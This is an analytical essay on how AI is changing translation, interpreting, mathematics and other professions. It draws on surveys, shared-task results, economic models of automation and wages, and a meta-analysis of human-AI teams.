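Where the law doesn't require a check, specialists depend on being better or safer to use than the machine. Their lead in terminology is small. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that a fairly small model used 94.2% of the required terms correctly, 2.2 percentage points below the human translation. However, the task's organisers gave the systems the terms. A translator of a new contract may first have to work out the right term in another country's law, where the same concept may not exist.

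Confidentiality also keeps some work with people. It was the main reason Mao and Zheng's participants gave for not using AI, since many had signed agreements not to share clients' documents. But this obstacle depends on where the software runs, and two agency translators began using AI once their employers had installed it on secure local servers.

Liability is probably a more durable reason to keep a human reviewer. A drug company that publishes a wrong dose needs to show that it took reasonable care, and a qualified reviewer's approval is good evidence of that. But one pharmaceutical company in the study was considering replacing its translators with AI, so not every employer is convinced that the approval is worth the salary.

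### Interpreting

Interpreters translate speech as people talk, coping with accents, interruptions and unfinished sentences. In a clinic or courtroom, they can ask a speaker to repeat or clarify something. Speech was the hardest category for machines in the 2025 WMT test. The best system for English to Estonian scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. The speech score was probably lower because the systems relied partly on automatic transcripts that contained errors.

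The test is only indirect evidence about interpreting. The recordings lasted 30 to 50 seconds, the systems didn't have to keep up with a speaker, and nobody could ask a question. Live work is harder for humans too, since an interpreter working at speed makes more mistakes than a translator who can replay the recording. The 2026 results suggest the best models have come close to human quality on recorded speech, so skill alone may not protect interpreters for long.

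The law protects some interpreters' work. A 1978 statute requires American federal judges to use a certified interpreter, if one is reasonably available, when the government brings a case and a party or witness can't follow the proceedings in English. The health regulation requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. These rules protect more work than a rule requiring only a signature, because an interpreter has to be present for the whole conversation, however good the software is.

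At conferences and business meetings, the organiser can choose whether to use an interpreter. Mao and Zheng cite earlier research in which AI-generated subtitles changed where interpreters focused their attention and made them less visible as mediators between cultures. Audiences who can read subtitles may stop listening to the interpreter long before organisers stop using one.

### Literary translation

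Fiction received the highest machine scores in the 2025 test. The best system for each English pair scored between 87 and 99, except in Maasai, where even human translation scored below 10. These scores are not a good measure of what literary translators do. The English text was the first two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and the organisers had selected the news and speech for difficulty but not the story. Annotators also scored translations mainly by marking errors, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice or the reader's enjoyment.

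Literary translation is the part of this profession that most clearly depends on taste. A translator may have to choose between keeping a joke accurate and keeping it funny, and two good translators can choose differently. Book translators told Mao and Zheng that they were concentrating on the author's voice and on subtleties of context. They believe they are better than AI at these, though this is their own opinion rather than a measured result.

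A preference for humans protects translators less than it protects chess players, because spectators can see who is playing, while many readers never look at the translator's name. One game translator in the study found that someone had credited his creative work to AI. If readers can't tell human translation from machine translation, their preference helps translators only when the publisher labels the work honestly and readers care enough to pay more.

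Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2026 European survey that found more business in entertainment, arts and culture, which suggests some demand in those fields. But fewer than 30% of their own Quebec respondents specialise in them. The most common answer was "generalist", and generalists do the kind of work machines handle best.

### What translators say about the change

Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. Of about 2,750 members, 175 completed the questionnaire and others answered parts of it. Most agreed that their work was moving from translation towards post-editing. AI was making 29.4% think of leaving the profession, while 17.8% were undecided and 52.8% said it was not. Yet 44% had mixed feelings about AI, about twice as many as had negative ones.

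The survey could overstate the trouble, because worried translators had more reason to answer. It could also understate the trouble, because people who had already left the association received no invitation. Nearly half of the respondents had more than 20 years of experience, and they may keep clients more easily than beginners find them.

Mao and Zheng asked their interviewees to describe their role before and after they started using AI. About half described it the same way both times. Among the rest, favourable new descriptions, such as "supervisors", "gatekeepers" and "word surgeons", were more common than unfavourable ones, such as "word babysitters" and "scapegoats". A "scapegoat" is still accountable for the text but has little control over it, and often earns less. Beginners were more likely to feel downgraded.

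Mao and Zheng recommend that translators learn more about AI because, in their survey of 268 users, those who knew more about it were less dissatisfied. That may be good advice, but the evidence for it is weak. Their statistical model explained only 8.5% of the variation in dissatisfaction, and translators who are doing well with AI have more reason to learn about it. Training also can't restore rates that clients have cut.

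The checking role needs new people who can translate well enough to find a machine's mistakes. Trainees used to learn on simple, general texts, which clients now give to machines. Work placements could replace some of that practice, but of the 48 Quebec translators able to supervise a student, 13 were no longer willing because of AI and another 10 were less willing than before.

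## Mathematics: choosing problems and understanding answers

No law requires a licence to prove a theorem or a human signature on a proof, so mathematicians had even less legal protection than translators when AI began to solve major open problems in 2026. The evidence about their work covers less than a year, and much of it is opinion from people still in shock. Human advice helped chess engines for only a few years, so the ways mathematicians now work with AI may not last either.

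### Six months of results

In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

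djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. The ranking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a problem's depth, but it favours old problems with well-known names, which AI companies have the most reason to attack. The rate for the lesser questions that fill most research papers could be higher, because they are easier, or lower, because fewer people have tried them on a model.

Few of the results were counterexamples, which a computer might find just by searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

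The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%. No human has a record like that, but the model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it tried.

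### What a machine-checked proof settles

A referee checks an ordinary proof line by line, looking for a step that doesn't follow. A computer can do this for a formal proof.

1. A person or an AI writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language, usually one called Lean.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof in the same language.
3. A program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and earlier steps.
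4. If every step passes, the theorem is true as written.

People no longer have to check the steps of a proof, and for the largest proofs they hardly could. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge announced his proof in four pages, but the Lean archive has 17 million lines. Reading it at one second per line would take about 4,700 hours, more than two years of full-time work.

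The program can't check whether the theorem as written is the one its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If someone wrote "p or p + 2 is prime" by mistake, the statement would only mean that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved over 2,000 years ago, and the program would accept a proof of it. A mistake in a definition is harder to spot. If the file defined a prime as any odd number above 1, the statement of the conjecture would look right but be trivial to prove.

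A milder problem of this kind affected OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the proof and report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They write that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

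How much work this leaves depends on the problem. Mathematicians agreed long ago on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, but Douglas and colleagues had to compare OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones in both physics and mathematics. In the October batch, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A person or a program still had to check the steps in the other 216 or so. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

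AI can now also turn ordinary proofs into formal ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The person who checks the result may only have to compare a page or two of definitions with the original. But she has to know the subject well enough to notice an omission, like a post-editor looking for a missing "not".

### Choosing questions

OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already chosen and stated. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, considers good problems scarce. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding the digit of pi at position 10^10^10, but Tao (2026) points out that most aren't worth attention. They show no sign of leading to other questions, or they are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from the attempt. He worries that AI is using up the good ones.

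Publishing a good problem has also become riskier. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can give the link to a model and wait an hour or two. Mathematicians who used to share problems to attract collaborators now have a reason to keep them private, which would leave students with fewer examples of good taste.

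Other mathematicians are attempting more of their own questions. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité had years of notes on things that looked interesting, and with AI he has finally started on them (Idrissi, 2026, *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*). Taste in problems mattered partly because a bad choice could waste three years. If an attempt takes an afternoon, a bad choice wastes little time, and more of the skill lies in deciding which answers deserve attention, which a mathematician faced with 372 new manuscripts has to do before she reads them.

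Software already judges which mathematical problems are important. For *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), ProofAtlas had language models compare pairs of problems, then combined the results into a ranking of 1,273 candidates. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. The criteria include fame, so a model can do well by repeating what mathematicians have already written. A better test of taste would be to give a model only papers from before some date and have it predict which problems would prove fruitful.

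### Definitions and explanations

There is little evidence on whether AI can form useful definitions. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) lists creating concepts, along with choosing the problem and organising a theory, among the contributions for which people should still get credit. Guo offers this as a principle for judging papers, not as a finding about what AI can do.

AI can apply existing concepts in surprising places. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another field. According to *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians, he found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative. Much human research also consists of this kind of transfer, though the trick that AI applied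 here was invented by people.

AI also does some of the explaining. Idrissi asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, and has two or three of them look for faults in a promising argument before he reads it critically himself. Even so, OpenAI recruited outside experts for three of its October results, including Yang–Mills. According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), their duties include understanding each proof and writing an account that people can follow. OpenAI may have wanted the experts mainly for their credibility, so this doesn't show that the model couldn't have written such an account.

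*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. That would reward work mathematicians value, but if models learn to write explanations as good as mathematicians' own, an explanation will be no better evidence of its author's ability than a proof is.

### Credit and authorship

The Yang–Mills committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

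The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is more bitter. In September OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and they had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether it did and isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work early. Buckmaster also says that someone at OpenAI proposed that he write up the result as sole author, leaving out Alpöge, who works for a competitor. In *No. 025*, Torres (2026) summarises Buckmaster's account and cites the mathematician Olga Holtz, who argues that a Lean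 check can't settle credit or show that the discovery was fair.

Mathematicians and companies also disagree about who can be an author. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI in mathematics, reserves authorship for humans. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that the declaration had over 2,100 signatures and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union.

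Readers use the name on a paper to learn both who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes. Listing Claude may be the most accurate way to credit the ideas, but Claude has no job or reputation to lose if the proof is wrong. A company listed as the author can at least withdraw a faulty paper. A human author can answer for mistakes too, but if she only typed in the problem, her name misleads readers about who had the ideas.

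Guo would not count anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Under this rule, a proof that could get a young mathematician a job one year might not count at all the next.

### Learning from problems

Students learn from problems they fail to solve. When Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls taking the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those. Starting from 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, this gives

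7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He noticed that taking repeated differences of consecutive nth powers always leads to a constant, n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This observation didn't prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials better when he studied them later.

Gowers started with a case that Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier, and this did not harm him. An existing answer is a bigger problem for doctoral students, because a thesis has to contain something new. As a graduate student, Henry Yuen fell in love with a problem in quantum information theory, and he proved a partial result in 2016. OpenAI's AI has now proved the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he learned from working on the problem that he could solve hard problems people cared about. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on it and made little progress.

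*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) calls for graduate schools and hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams, because a list of papers no longer shows what someone can do. An oral exam tests what a person can do alone, as a chess game does when engines are banned. But it doesn't replace the years of work on an unsolved problem that used to prepare students for research.

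### Is understanding the goal?

Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) on 11 September. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution usually meant that someone had found a new idea, which others then explained and simplified until it reached textbooks. The medallists think AI companies have made the number of solutions the goal. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they complain that companies rush out results without allowing time for careful writing or citation, and argue that even good ideas from AI need mathematicians to develop them. The mathematician William Thurston expressed a similar view of the goal in 1994: "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

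Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but thinks it treats one temperament as the right one. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do that. For them, AI has taken over part of what they want to do. Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but says the company has never paid him.

A more damaging objection is that machines may also supply understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs without understanding them. He adds that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood,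 and that building on machine-checked proofs only extends this habit.

Whether mathematicians are still needed to understand answers depends on why people want that understanding. If they want it because it leads to further results, a machine that produces those results can replace the mathematician. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find some. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the results too. Funders who pay for practical uses might be happy to do so.

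If people want to understand mathematics themselves, a machine can explain it to them but can't understand it for them. That makes this goal safer from automation, but it is also harder to finance. András Juhász of Oxford notes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians have often struggled to justify their work to funding agencies, even when they were the only ones who could do it. They lack the paying audience that chess players have, but many teach, and students still take courses on theorems proved centuries ago.

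## What separates the roles that stayed from those that went

Machines became better at a central task in each of these fields, but some roles nearly vanished while others became better paid. The table compares ten roles and gives the best explanation for each. The possible explanations are leftover human skill, growing demand, law and liability, preference for a human, and rules that exclude machines.

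| Role | What happened | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Engine adviser in chess | Helped win tournaments in 2005–2008, had a small lead in 2014, now has little chance of winning games | Leftover skill, which faded |
| Second | Still works for leading players, choosing what to study while engines evaluate it | Leftover skill, useful because of the ban on engines |
| Competitor | Still plays for titles and prize money | Exclusion of machines; preference for a human |
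| Teacher of chess or Go | Lost some practice and analysis to machines, still explains moves; numbers unknown | Leftover skill |
| Second mammogram reader | Did about 86% fewer readings in the Swedish trial | None |
| Signing radiologist, United States | More jobs, higher pay, many vacancies | Law; growing demand; leftover skill |
| General translator | Less work, lower rates, more correcting of machine drafts | Leftover skill, which is fading; law for some texts |
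| Literary translator | Some signs of demand, no good figures | Preference for a human, mostly untested |
| Interpreter | Has legal protection in courts and hospitals, less at conferences | Law; leftover skill in live speech |
| Mathematician | Has lost many famous problems to AI, still chooses questions and interprets answers | Leftover skill, so far |

With five explanations, it is easy to find one that fits after the fact, so a harder test is to look for roles that shrank even though an explanation applied to them.

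### Skill that is no longer worth its cost

If a role rests only on leftover skill, we would expect it to decline as the machine improves and the skill loses its value, as the engine adviser's role did. But a role can also go while the skill is still useful. The Swedish trial didn't test two radiologists with AI, so a second reader might still have found a few more cancers. Screening programmes can do without a second reader because the results are good enough and radiologists are scarce.

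Chess seconds, who help players prepare for games, have kept their role even though engines have played better than they do for two decades. But their skills are useful only because players are banned from consulting engines during games. Without the ban, players would hardly need to remember anything they had prepared.

### Why losing tasks can make a worker more valuable

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the O-ring model to a single job, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. For a job with n tasks,

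output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

The quality of a person's work on a task is proportional to the time she spends on it. When a machine takes over a task, she can spend more time on each of the others.

Suppose a job has four tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The worker has eight hours, and each hour spent on a task adds half a unit to its quality. She spends two hours on each task, so every quality is 1 and so is the output. A machine then takes over one task at quality 1. She now has 2.67 hours for each remaining task, which raises their quality to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.4. Even if the machine did its task only half as well as she had, output would rise to about 1.2.

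If machines take over three of the worker's tasks at quality 1, she spends all eight hours on the last one, and output is 4. If her employer also gave that task to a machine of quality 1, output would fall back to 1. In this model, she is therefore hard to replace right up until a machine can do the last task at quality 4, at which point she becomes unnecessary.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure scores, which add up the tasks AI can do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. But their assumption that workers will use the time saved to do their remaining tasks better is optimistic. A radiologist who spends four times as long explaining a diagnosis doesn't explain it four times as well, and her hospital may prefer to give her more scans. The last task left to people is also often checking the machine's work, which helps only if they can still do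 it.

The number of tasks in a role matters too. Suppose automating one task costs an employer $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the employer still has to pay her afterwards, but if it is her only remaining task, the employer saves her whole salary. Imas therefore expects employers to try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks.

This fits the table rather well. The engine adviser and the second mammogram reader each had essentially one task, and a general translator has few, while the signing radiologist has many. Since the same doctor may be a second reader in the morning and advise surgeons in the afternoon, her expertise can't explain why one role shrank and the other didn't. The competitor is an exception, because machines do the role's one central task far better but the rules keep them out.

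### When cheaper work creates more of it

Whether higher productivity adds or removes jobs depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price. If each worker produces g times as much, the price falls in proportion and e stays constant, then

new employment / old employment = g^(e − 1)

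If productivity doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, employment rises by 41%, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. Employment falls by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5 and doesn't change if it is 1.

This formula is hard to apply to the ten roles because the elasticities are mostly unknown. Imas, who also works for Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists lack such data for consumer demand in general. In radiology, reading scans faster may not lower their price at all, since insurers set much of it and patients seldom choose a scan because it is cheap.

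Translation shows a bigger problem with the demand explanation. Demand for translation may be very elastic, but human translators never see most of the extra text. Growing demand creates human work only if each extra unit needs a person, so it can't protect a role by itself. American radiologists benefit from growth in scans because of Medicare's payment rule.

### Why a required signature doesn't guarantee pay

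American radiologists and certified translators both provide legally required signatures for work that a machine may have mostly done. Radiologists' pay has risen, while translators report falling rates. One likely reason is that few people are allowed to sign a radiology report, because doctors need years of training and training places are limited. American immigration authorities, by contrast, accept a signed translation from anyone competent in both languages.

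Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effect on pay depends more generally on which tasks a machine takes over. When it takes over the simpler tasks in an occupation, fewer people can do what remains, and their wages rise. When it takes over the most expert tasks, more people qualify and wages tend to fall. Imas gives their examples in *What will be scarce?*. Accounting software took over the simple part of bookkeeping, leaving fewer but better-paid clerks. Inventory systems took over the hard part of warehouse work, and employment rose while wages fell.

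Translators don't fit neatly into either pattern. Clients gave the simple texts to machines, which should have left people with harder, better-paid work, but rates fell. Machines may also have taken over an expert task, writing good sentences in the other language. Or perhaps too many translators still compete for the harder work, and pay will recover once some have left, though a translator who loses a third of her income now may not be able to wait that long. The available surveys can't show which explanation is right.

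### Will people pay more for human work?

Some of the optimism about human work rests on the idea that people will pay extra for something because a person made it. In an experiment that Imas describes in the same essay, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated print by 21%. These figures measure the premium for exclusivity, not how much more people paid for human art than for AI art. Imas takes them as evidence that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce.

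Columbia Business School reports a more direct comparison, in which participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made. But they valued human-made art more than usual only when they saw it next to AI art, not when AI wasn't mentioned. This premium is therefore little help to artists whose buyers don't compare their work with AI art.

People's stated preferences may also not affect what they pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that an AI had written it, and the others believed Brown had. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending.

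Readers who knew about the AI thought the story was less authentic and more predictable. Yet both groups offered about 18 cents on average, differing by only 0.2 cents, and were willing to do about the same amount of typing to reach the ending. Even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more, the label made no significant difference to what they would pay. The stakes were small, and people who have started a story may want to finish it whoever wrote it. Someone choosing a $25 novel in a shop might behave differently.

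The two kinds of result are compatible if people care more about origin when they want to own something than when they want to know how a story ends. That would be bad for literary translators, whose work is more like the story than the print.

Imas expects the preference to support many jobs as people get richer, including jobs in teaching, nursing and hospitality. He points out that such fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans, but this is weak evidence for a preference because machines can't yet do most of these jobs. We would have to see what customers pay once there is a good automated alternative. He also cites Starbucks, which hired more baristas per store after concluding that it had automated too much. That evidence is weak too, because the company credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes on cups.

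The economist Phil Trammell doubts that the preference will keep a large share of spending with people. He calls goods "human-intrinsic" when a human has to provide them, a term that also appears in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian of the distant past predicting what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. The Mongolian might have expected people to tire of yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but thinks it will remain substantial. Trammell's objection is persuasive about the share, but if an economy grows enough, it can have more singers than before while spending only a tiny share on them.

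McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, are also cautious about the number of jobs. They note that industrialisation generally drove down craft workers' earnings, though some handmade goods now sell at a premium. A premium also attracts fakes, and the platform that certifies human work may keep most of the extra money. They distinguish between paying for a relationship, as with a therapist, paying for an object's origin, and paying for someone to be accountable. The last depends more on law than on taste, so the radiologist's signature would keep its value even if patients didn't care who read their scans.

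### Who enforces a ban on machines

Competitors have the clearest protection from machines, but someone has to enforce it. FIDE can search players and ban cheats, and the public pays attention to the titles it awards. Online poker sites can't search anyone, so they have a harder time protecting human players.

Mathematicians have tried something similar with authorship, which the Leiden Declaration reserves for humans, but nobody can stop a stranger from giving an open problem to a model. Artists can use Cara, a portfolio site that prohibits AI-generated work. McGurk and Khachaturov consider Cara early evidence of a separate market for human art, but not of a lasting price premium.

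A ban also makes sense only where people don't need the machine's output. Nobody is worse off because Gukesh plays a weaker chess move than Stockfish would. But if a hospital banned a program that finds cancers its doctors miss, it would protect the doctors and leave some patients' cancers undetected.

### Comparative advantage and the four-cent wage

One could argue that comparative advantage will always leave people with work, however good machines become. This principle, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, is that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least.

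Suppose an AI can make 100 units of A or 50 units of B in an hour, and a person can make 1 A or 2 B. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 A for every B it makes, while she gives up only half an A, so she should make B. The 2 B she makes in an hour save the AI 2.4 minutes, in which it can make 4 more A, whereas she could have made only 1 A herself in that hour.

So she has useful work to do, but not necessarily at a living wage. If anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like for $1 each, 50 B cost $1 and the 2 B she makes in an hour cost $0.04, so no employer will pay her more than that per hour. For her to earn $20 an hour, an hour of AI would have to cost $500.

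The 4 cents she earns in an hour will buy 4 units of A or 2 of B, so she can afford at least as much of these goods as she could have made alone. Her problem is paying for things that AI hasn't made cheap. If her rent is $1,000 a month, she would have to work 25,000 hours to pay it, and a month has only about 730 hours.

She is worth even the 4 cents only if involving her takes none of the AI's time. If the AI has to spend more than 2.4 minutes briefing her and checking her work for each hour she works, she is not worth hiring even for free. Something similar happened to human operators in freestyle chess, who could lose time and mistype moves while relaying the engine's choices.

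*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows another way the principle can fail. An AI may carry out a chain of steps. If the one step a person does relatively well is in the middle, letting the AI do it too can be cheaper than handing the work to the person and back.

### An economy that no longer needs the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run,

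highest possible wage = price of computing power × amount needed to replace the worker

In the four-cent example, the price is $1 an hour and the amount is 0.04 hours.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Other work is supplementary. People value it, but the economy can grow without more of it. Hospitality, crafts and judging court cases may be supplementary.

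He concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside the machines. Comparative advantage won't leave any of these tasks to people alone, because the number of human hours is fixed. A task that only people did couldn't grow with the rest of the economy and would hold it back. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, at wages below the cap, because people do it cheaply enough that automating it isn't worth the computing power.

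This is consistent with the O-ring model, where workers benefit from being in the bottleneck, because the two models describe different stages. A worker in a bottleneck is valuable while no machine can do her part, but her high pay is a reason to build one that can. New York's public hospitals want to replace some radiologists for this reason.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income also can't exceed people's share of all computing power, with each person counted as the computing power needed to replace them. If machines had nine times as much as people, workers would receive at most 10% of income. Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI, because otherwise some workers could leave the AI economy and produce things the old way. He acknowledges that this argument fails if they need other scarce resources, such as land, for which they would have to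 compete with the AI economy, as in the example of the woman with the $1,000 rent.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers will gain, because Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's workers start from an economy that is already partly automated. They also doubt that computing power can replace athletes, since the human struggle is part of what spectators value. Chess supports this view, since a program on an ordinary computer can beat the world champion, but no amount of computing power lets it take his place in the match. His pay therefore has no such cap and depends on what audiences and sponsors will spend. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo's conclusion about growth can still hold despite this objection, because the economy needs to automate only enough tasks to keep growing.

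### How far ten roles can take us

These cases are a poor sample of human work. AI companies chose chess, Go and poker partly because success was easy to measure, and radiology became famous because a confident prediction about it failed. People in less famous jobs may have fared worse. Imas reminded Patel of telephone operators, whose work machines took over between about 1920 and 1940. The operators had no audience, and no rule required a human's signature or banned machines. They found other jobs, but at lower pay.

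The cases are also at different stages. Chess players have had about twenty years to adapt to superhuman engines, while mathematicians have had less than one year. In 2006, a table like this one would have listed the engine adviser among the roles that stayed. Some of the roles it lists that way now may also disappear.

Even accurate headcounts would miss changes in pay and in who can enter a profession. An occupation can keep all its experienced members for ten years while beginners find no work to learn on. Headcounts would also miss what people can lose while keeping their jobs. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value knowing that the result depends on them. A credible machine alternative takes some of that away, even if nobody is dismissed. Lee Sedol could have kept playing professional Go, since the rules protected his place, but he no longer wanted to.

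A better test would record predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Imas has made a testable one. He thinks long-haul truck drivers are in more danger than management consultants because most of a driver's job is the single task of driving, even though consultants have higher exposure scores.

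## Can people check AI systems that outperform them?

Much of the work left to radiologists, translators and mathematicians is checking machine output. A person can do this usefully even when the machine is better at the task, because she only has to catch some of its mistakes. But she will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. As the machine improves, there are fewer mistakes for her to catch and more correct answers that she could wrongly overrule.

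### When a reviewer improves the result

Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, and replaces a share f of the right answers with wrong ones. Then

accuracy without the reviewer = 1 − e

accuracy with the reviewer = (1 − e) × (1 − f) + c × e

so she improves accuracy only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

The left side is the errors she fixes, and the right side is the correct answers she makes wrong. The table shows how many correct answers she can make wrong without lowering overall accuracy if she fixes half of the errors.

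| Machine's error rate | Share of right answers she can spoil before she does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a machine's errors but spoils 5% of its right answers. If the machine is 80% accurate, she raises accuracy to 86%. If it is 98% accurate, the same rates of correction and spoilage lower accuracy to about 94%.

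A reviewer who trusts the machine too much lets errors through, which lowers c, and one who trusts it too little overrules right answers, which raises f. A manager can test a reviewer by looking only at the cases where she overruled the machine, if someone can find out the right answers. The reviewer helps if she changed more wrong answers to right ones than right answers to wrong ones.

This explains why the chess adviser stopped being useful. Engines now make fewer errors, so e has fallen, and people have more trouble spotting the errors that remain, so c has fallen too. Suppose an engine errs on one move in 200 and its adviser catches a tenth of those errors. He then corrects about one move in 2,000, or one in 50 games of 40 moves, and mistyping a single move in those 50 games would cancel out his contribution. These numbers are invented, but a low c fits the simulation by Shoresh and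 Loewenstein, where the weaker partner's valuable moves were few and hard to find.

The inequality gives equal weight to all mistakes. If a missed error is much more harmful than an unnecessary correction, as a missed cancer is than an extra test, each side has to be multiplied by the harm that kind of mistake does. A reviewer can then be worth having even if she lowers accuracy.

### What 106 experiments found

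*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
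| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than alone. But when the AI was already better than the person, adding the person usually made the result worse.

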